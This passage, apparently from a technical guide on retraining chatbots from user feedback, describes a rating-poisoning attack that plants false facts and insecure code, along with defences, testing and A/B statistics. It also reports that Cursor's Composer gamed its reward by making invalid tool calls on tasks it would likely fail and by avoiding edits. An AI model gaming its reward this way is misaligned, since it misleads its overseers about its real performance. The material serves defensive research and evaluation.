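Trolls make a model worse in general, which a developer will probably notice. An attacker may instead want to make it worse at only one task. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) showed that someone with an ordinary user's access could do this through ratings alone.

The researchers assume an attacker who can write messages and rate replies, but can't write the replies or edit the training data. They also assume that the developer trains on the ratings without removing the attacker's. In the main tests, 10% of the 2,000 records were poisoned, and the rest came from a public preference dataset. The researchers used KTO to train a 7-billion-parameter model.

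The researchers then gave the model a choice between a true and a false statement. The share of false answers rose from about one in twenty to between a half and two-thirds for an invented animal, and from about a third to four-fifths for financial news. When they asked the model to write code, about 60% of its solutions contained the security weakness that the attacker had promoted. The model's score on a general knowledge benchmark hardly changed. Adding many more ordinary records didn't remove the effect, so a developer can't rely on honest users to dilute an attack.

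The results for false facts are weaker than they look. Random guessing between two statements would pick the false one half the time, so the model may only have become unsure about the invented animal. With the usual amounts of poisoned data, the model still gave its original answers to open questions about the animal or the news. In a larger test with half the data poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time.

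The paper calls the effect under DPO comparable, but the figures it reports are much lower, about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. The researchers simulated the attacker's records and couldn't examine the safeguards in commercial products. They showed that ordinary access can be enough to change a model, but they didn't show that one person has changed a major chatbot.

The code result is more worrying because it appeared in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does, such as writing insecure code, is easier than replacing what it knows with a new claim.

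### Defences and their costs

Filters for private data, toxic requests and duplicates aren't designed to catch a polite message with a false rating. *LLM Hypnosis* didn't test any defences, but other researchers have tested some.

| Defence | Evidence | Honest feedback it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on ratings per user | Cost estimates for attacks on a chatbot ranking | Frequent ratings from small groups |
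| Agreement among users | Mathematical guarantees under strict assumptions | Minority needs and rarely discussed subjects |
| Comparison with a trusted reward model | The small test on BlenderBot 3 messages, using a safety classifier | Anything the paid annotators didn't know or value |
| Removing the most influential pairs | Tests on three preference datasets, mostly with simple models | Some of the most informative comparisons |
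| Checks on specific facts | None of these studies tested them | True corrections that contradict the answer key |
| Provenance records and rollback | None of these studies tested them against poisoned votes | Everything learned from the same batch |

Caps make an attack more expensive because the attacker needs more accounts. If each account can give only five ratings, an attacker who needs 200 ratings must use 40 accounts. Requiring a login linked to a phone number or email address makes each account harder to get. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), which describes work with Chatbot Arena on such measures, estimates that an attack on an undefended ranking would cost only about $440.

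They also tested a detector that compared each user's votes with the normal pattern. It caught attackers who voted at random when they weren't voting for their chosen model, but missed those who followed the public ranking instead. The researchers conclude that a wealthy attacker could still hire many people to vote. Caps can also make the developer lose honest feedback. If only a few people use a chatbot in Welsh and each rates many replies, a strict cap would discard most of the feedback on its Welsh.

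A developer could instead train only on judgments that several independent users share. In a chat product, usually only one person sees each reply, so the developer would have to group similar requests or show the same reply to several people. Honest users may also disagree because their tastes differ. Zhao and colleagues found very little agreement among four committed students who judged answers to open-ended questions. Disagreement therefore can't distinguish bad raters from people with different standards, and attackers can avoid detection by targeting subjective questions.

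Taking the median limits how much one person can change the result. Suppose five users' ratings show how much each values tables, from 0 to 10. If four honest users score 7, 8, 8 and 9 and an attacker scores 0, the mean falls to 6.4 but the median stays at 8. If instead three users score 8 and two blind users score 0 because their screen readers handle tables badly, the median is still 8, so the result doesn't reflect the blind users' difficulty.

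*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of conflict is hard to avoid. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make an existing training method perform almost arbitrarily badly. But any method that completely removes the incentive to lie can, in the worst case, achieve no more than a tenth of the best possible benefit with ten raters, and an even smaller share with more raters. The paper's compromise method estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median. It leaves only a small incentive to lie if each person rates enough varied examples, which few users of a public chatbot do.

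A trusted reward model, trained only on paid annotators' labels, addresses the weakness that gaslight trolls exploited, because attackers can't influence what it learns. But if a developer keeps only the user ratings that match the model's predictions, users can't teach the chatbot anything that the annotators didn't already know. The developer could instead have people review the ratings that don't match, which costs more but could keep feedback like the nurse's.

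Other methods work without trusted labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) weights each comparison by how reliable it seems. The method depends on most comparisons being honest. In the example of the little-known medicine, the five honest votes might look like the unreliable ones.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) propose a method that doesn't require identifying the false labels. The developer estimates the largest number of labels an attacker could have reversed, then removes that many pairs, choosing those whose reversal would affect training most. A gentler version reduces their weight instead. The researchers prove limits on how far an attack can then shift training, mainly for a simple class of models. The pairs with the most influence are those whose two replies differ most in the model's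 representation, so the method can discard useful comparisons even when nobody has attacked.

Developers can check specific facts to detect the damage from poisoned feedback instead of trying to identify the attacker. They ask the model the same questions before and after training, including open questions and coding tasks, and investigate any unexpected change. Since nobody can list every fact worth checking, they could write new questions about subjects on which a few accounts supplied most of the ratings. This method doesn't discard any feedback in advance, but a changed answer isn't always a sign of poisoning. For example, if 40 users correctly report that a museum has closed, a developer using an old answer key could mistake their correction for an attack.

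If a check fails, provenance records show which accounts, ratings and training runs contributed to the change. The developer can restore the previous model, exclude the suspicious records and train again. Training in large batches, as Shuster and colleagues planned for BlenderBot 3, leaves time for such checks before each release. But rollback also removes what the model learned from honest users in the same batch, so the developer should keep honest users' records for the next run. The developer should also set the suspicious records aside for review instead of deleting them immediately.

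## Testing the trained model and repeating the cycle

Training on even carefully filtered feedback can make a model worse, so developers need to test each new version before releasing it to everyone. They can run the first tests on stored conversations, where a bad reply harms nobody. Only a version that passes should reach users, starting with a small share of them.

### Splitting the data

If the same user's conversations appear in both the training and test sets, the model can score well by having learned that person's habits. Developers can prevent this by putting all of each user's conversations in one set or the other. They can also test on conversations that took place after the ones used for training, which shows how well the model handles newer requests, as it will have to in use.

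A developer can separate the training and test data by both user and date. The developer divides users into two groups at random, trains the model on the first group's conversations up to a certain date, and tests it on the second group's conversations after that date. People copy prompts from each other, so the developer should also remove near-duplicates that appear in both the training and test data.

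*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a customer-support assistant at Airbnb by splitting the annotations by time, with 90% for training and 10% for testing. Testing on later data is especially important for reward models. Nie and colleagues trained reward models on annotators' choices during live chats, but on later batches the models picked the preferred reply only 50% to 55% of the time, when guessing would score 50%.

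The test also needs reliable labels. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of replies. Training raised a reward model's accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2% on a test set with one randomly chosen label per pair, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on the pairs where all three annotators agreed, so noise in the single labels had hidden most of the improvement.

### What to compare the model with

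Comparing the new model with the old one shows whether the training helped, but not whether the feedback did. To test the feedback, the developer needs to train two more models with the same method and number of records. One is trained on randomly chosen turns, and the other on new answers to the requests in the feedback data, written without using the feedback. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' first study, the model trained on random turns scored within three points of the one trained on praised replies. If either model does as well as the one trained on feedback, the test has detected no benefit from the feedback.

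The developer should train several copies of each version, because chance can matter a great deal in small training runs.

### Measuring the faults users complained about

Overall approval is a poor test of whether a particular fault has been fixed. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) sorts by cause 495 thumbs-down ratings of NVInfo, a chatbot that answers questions about NVIDIA. In 26 of these cases, the system had sent the question to the wrong component. For example, a question about vacation days in Canada went to the "Holiday Expert" instead of the "Policies Expert".

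NVInfo also had 729 thumbs-up ratings, so its approval rate was 59.6%. If the team fixed all 26 errors and those users all clicked thumbs-up instead, approval would rise to only 61.7%. With so few clicks, a change of that size could easily be due to chance. A test made up of questions the old system misrouted would show the improvement clearly.

For the database command, the developer could write 200 new requests with various conditions, run the model's commands on a test database and count how many delete the wrong accounts. Some requests should have no time limit, to check that the model hasn't learned to add one to every command.

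### Checking accuracy, refusals and flattery

Training can fix one fault and create another that users don't notice. Zhao and colleagues finetuned Airbnb's assistant on replies that support staff had clearly preferred. Its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its citations less often matched the sources staff had chosen, and that score fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When the researchers kept only preferred replies that staff had also decided to use, the citation score was 0.137 and helpfulness was 0.718, so a developer who looked only at helpfulness would have chosen the first version.

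Accuracy, mistaken refusals, unsafe answers and flattery each need their own score and minimum for release. To tell whether a wrong answer comes from flattery or a lack of knowledge, a developer can ask each factual question three times: with no opinion from the user, with a correct opinion and with a mistaken one. If the model answers wrongly only after the mistaken opinion, the cause is flattery. OpenAI did not require a test of this kind before its April 2025 GPT-4o update.

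Checks that don't need an LLM judge are better, because a judge may score a polished reply higher than one that fixes the fault. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a suitable order for testing code suggestions. GitHub first runs the suggested code against unit tests and has a language model score it. Internal developers and experts in each programming language then try the model, and the A/B test comes last.

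### How many replies an A/B test needs

Rare reactions require very large tests. Suppose users add a heart to 0.1% of replies, as they did on Meta AI, and the developer wants to detect a 10% rise, to 0.11%. A standard formula gives the number of replies needed for each of the two versions:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

  = 7.84 × (0.000999 + 0.001099) / 0.0001²

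  ≈ 1.64 million
```

p1 is the old rate and p2 is the new one. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise from p1 to p2 if it is real.

| Old rate | New rate | Relative rise | Replies per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.105% | 5% | 6.4 million |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 10% | 1.64 million |
| 0.1% | 0.128% | 28% | 228,000 |
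| 10% | 11% | 10% | 14,700 |

Halving the change to be detected roughly quadruples the number of replies needed. Han and colleagues tested each version of Meta AI on at least a million prompts, which was more than enough to detect the 28% rise in hearts. With exactly a million prompts per version, they would have had only about a 56% chance of detecting a true rise of 9.7%, the smaller of their two results.

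The formula assumes that reactions are independent, but reactions from the same user are correlated because some people give hearts freely and others never do. If each user receives 20 replies and the correlation between one user's reactions is 0.05, the developer has to multiply n by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Each version then needs about 3.2 million replies, or 160,000 users.

The last row of the table shows why a more common signal, such as complaints in follow-up messages, makes testing easier. But a detector has to find those complaints, and its errors could differ between the two versions if the versions' replies lead people to write differently.

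### Running the test and stopping it

Nie and colleagues usually give each version 10% of traffic for a week. At that share, the heart test would need a product that sends about 32 million replies a week. A team with a smaller product could run the test for longer or choose a more common signal.

Before the test begins, the developer should write down the conditions for stopping it. One confirmed leak of another user's data should be enough to stop it. For more common faults, reviewers can read a random sample of conversations from both versions every day and stop the test if, for example, false claims of success exceed an agreed limit. If reviewers find no cases of a fault in 1,000 conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

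A developer can stop the test on any day if the model appears to be doing harm, but should wait until the planned end to declare success. Checking the heart rate every day for a week and stopping as soon as the difference looks significant raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 17%.

### What changes when the cycle repeats

In the second round, users react to replies from a model that the first round has changed. If that model has started refusing to answer legal questions, people may stop asking them, and the next dataset will contain few examples of what they wanted.

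Users may also adapt by spelling out every condition or taking difficult tasks elsewhere. Complaints would then fall even if the model hadn't improved. To check for this, a developer can test the new model on requests from before the first round and keep a small group of users on the old version for several months.

Once a model reliably includes the one-year limit, users stop complaining about its absence, so that correction disappears from new data. Training only on the latest feedback could then let the fault return. Zhao and colleagues found that retraining Airbnb's document search on a mixture of old and new annotations, rather than new ones alone, improved its precision by 8% on older data and 4% on recent data.

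Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, also found a large benefit from keeping old data. They trained a 410-million-parameter model for four rounds, using a larger reward model in place of human labellers. Each round added new preference pairs made from the latest version's responses. Training the next reward model on the pairs from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives they tried. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and even after four the model could still earn more reward from the trained reward model without scoring higher on the larger one.

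The effect of a consistent labelling error can also grow with each round. Suppose 1% of replies contain a needless compliment, and the labels make these replies 1.5 times as likely as others to enter the training data. If each new model gives needless compliments as often as its training data does, the share rises to 1.5% after one round, which is easy to miss. It reaches about 7% after five rounds and 37% after ten.

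### A study of nightly retraining

Kongsilp tested repeated training in 127 simulated runs lasting from a few days to a year. The models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each day, the model attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted. A judge then chose the attempts good enough to learn from, and the program finetuned the model overnight on these and recent examples from earlier days.

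In the shopping tasks, the smaller model had to find and buy a product that matched a request. It initially scored about 13 out of 100 on tasks kept out of training. The first experiment compared five ways of choosing what to learn, with four or five completed runs each.

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Average score after 14 days |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
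| The model's own judgment | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgment, after reading the user's words | 23.1 |
| Nothing (no training) | 14.2 |

The self-judging model reached 55 after a week, then fell by about half. In five runs of a year each, a self-judging model that also read the user's words peaked at about 52 on day 6 and ended the year at 5. A single run judged by the true outcome ended at 61. Changing the design of the parameters trained each night didn't prevent the decline.

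Kongsilp then used a separate model as the judge. It received the request and the user's reaction but not the result, and it didn't change during a run. The table shows five shopping runs for each of the judge's three versions.

| Version of the reader | Simulated users | Scores after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| First | Reacted plainly to the result | Four runs at 34–59, one at 6 |
| Second | Were sometimes polite, vague or silent | Two runs at 55 and 57, three at 0–3 |
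| Third | Same as for the second | Four runs at 53–60, one at 0 |

The second version scored polite resignation as success. In one case, the model bought nothing, the shopper thanked it for trying and left, and the reader gave the conversation the top score. Three runs trained on one to three such failures on the first night, collapsed the next day and never recovered. Kongsilp repeated the test with five more runs that weighted the examples differently and trained only after collecting five new ones. Two of these runs also ended at 0–3.

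The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. In recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Still, one run collapsed after learning from a single give-up. For two weeks, the other four stayed close to the runs judged by the true outcome, but they declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60.

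In the four surviving runs, failed attempts made up at most 10% of what the third version selected over those 60 days. But it accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when selection used the true outcome. A shortage of examples might explain the decline, although runs with the first reader kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer. Kongsilp leaves the cause open.

### When the customer can't see the result

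Kongsilp also used the third reader on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. In 80% of the attempts it chose, the agent had failed but the customer, who couldn't see the database, had thanked it. The table shows the percentage of test tasks that the 1.7-billion-parameter model completed before training and after 30 days, averaged over three runs.

| Judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom (never practised) | All tasks |
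|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 | 23 → 13 |
| Reader of reactions | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 | 23 → 4 |

Even training only on real successes lowered the overall score. About three quarters of those successes were airline tasks, so the training may have narrowed the model's skills. But the tests were small, so changes of less than about 10 points could be noise.

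Across 97 of the shopping runs, those with a higher share of failures among the chosen attempts tended to score lower on day 14 (rank correlation −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures. The first night provides better evidence, since every run started at about the same level. Of the 20 shopping runs that used a reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with a score of 0–3. None of the other 13 ended that low.

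The models were far smaller than those in commercial chatbots, and a larger model might be better at judging itself. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the shoppers. The third reader's labelling guide included an example almost identical to the polite give-up that the second had misjudged. The shopping model learned mainly to complete a purchase, which it did on 19% of test tasks before training and 99% after training on true outcomes. More varied skills might not appear or vanish so quickly. Finally, with every judge except the true outcome, the model got a second try at failed shopping attempts and trained on the successful retries, which could explain part of the gap between those judges and the true outcome.

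### Products that retrain in short cycles

Some companies already retrain deployed models on fresh feedback.

| Product | Source of feedback | Length of cycle | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab (code completion) | Programmers accept or reject suggestions | 1.5–2 hours | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance rate |
| Cursor Composer (coding agent) | Programmers' responses to its work | About 5 hours | 2.28% rise in edits that stay in the code, 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-ups |
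| Airbnb's support assistant | Staff compare and comment on suggested replies | Weeks, down from three months | 4.5% rise in suggestions used by staff |

Cursor released the new Tab model in September 2025. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a simplified version of its reward, which is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

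With 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate, programmers would accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. Cursor can collect enough feedback in two hours because Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, but few products could match that schedule.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar process at Cursor. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from interactions with the current version of Composer, and Cursor tests the updated model for serious declines before releasing it. Because the cycle is short, the feedback is nearly always about the same model that Cursor is training. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error for the A/B results in the table.

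Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward. The training program originally discarded attempts with invalid tool calls, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as bad examples. Composer then learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

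GitHub had a similar problem with its completion model, although its post doesn't describe short cycles. An early version trained with reinforcement learning added too many comments to code. GitHub also found that aiming for a high acceptance rate could favour short, simple suggestions, so it now measures how much accepted code programmers keep.

Airbnb's cycle is slower but collects richer feedback. Forty support workers annotated more than 5,000 cases while helping customers. They compared two suggested replies, explained their choice, and marked which documents were relevant or missing. They could check company policies and bookings, which made them better judges than the customers in Kongsilp's simulation. Airbnb's results therefore don't show that customers' own reactions would work as well.

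### When to halt the cycle

The most serious warning is a fall in real success while approval or the reward model's score rises. Version 12 of Meta's character model showed a similar split when its reward scores rose but people used it less. Other signs can appear before users notice a problem:

- A hand-checked sample of the new training records contains more failures than the previous round's sample.
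- One kind of behaviour keeps becoming more or less common without a good reason, as when Composer made fewer edits.
- Faults from earlier rounds return in the tests written for them.
- Most usable feedback comes from one task or a few users, or there is suddenly much less of it.
- The new model loses to a much older version. A loss of half a point per round is hard to detect, but it adds up to 10 points after 20 rounds.

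Developers should be careful about retraining a model automatically when its performance drops. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes a system for e-commerce risk management that starts retraining when a seven-day measure of its performance falls by 5%. That makes sense when fraudsters have changed their methods, but if bad labels from the last round caused the fall, another round with similar labels could reduce performance further.

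The developer should restore the last version that passed every test, then find out what went wrong in the data or the reward. Feedback collection can continue in the meantime. When training resumes, it may be safer to start from an earlier model than the latest one. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, starting each round from the original finetuned model was reliable, while runs that built on later versions often failed to recover from early mistakes.
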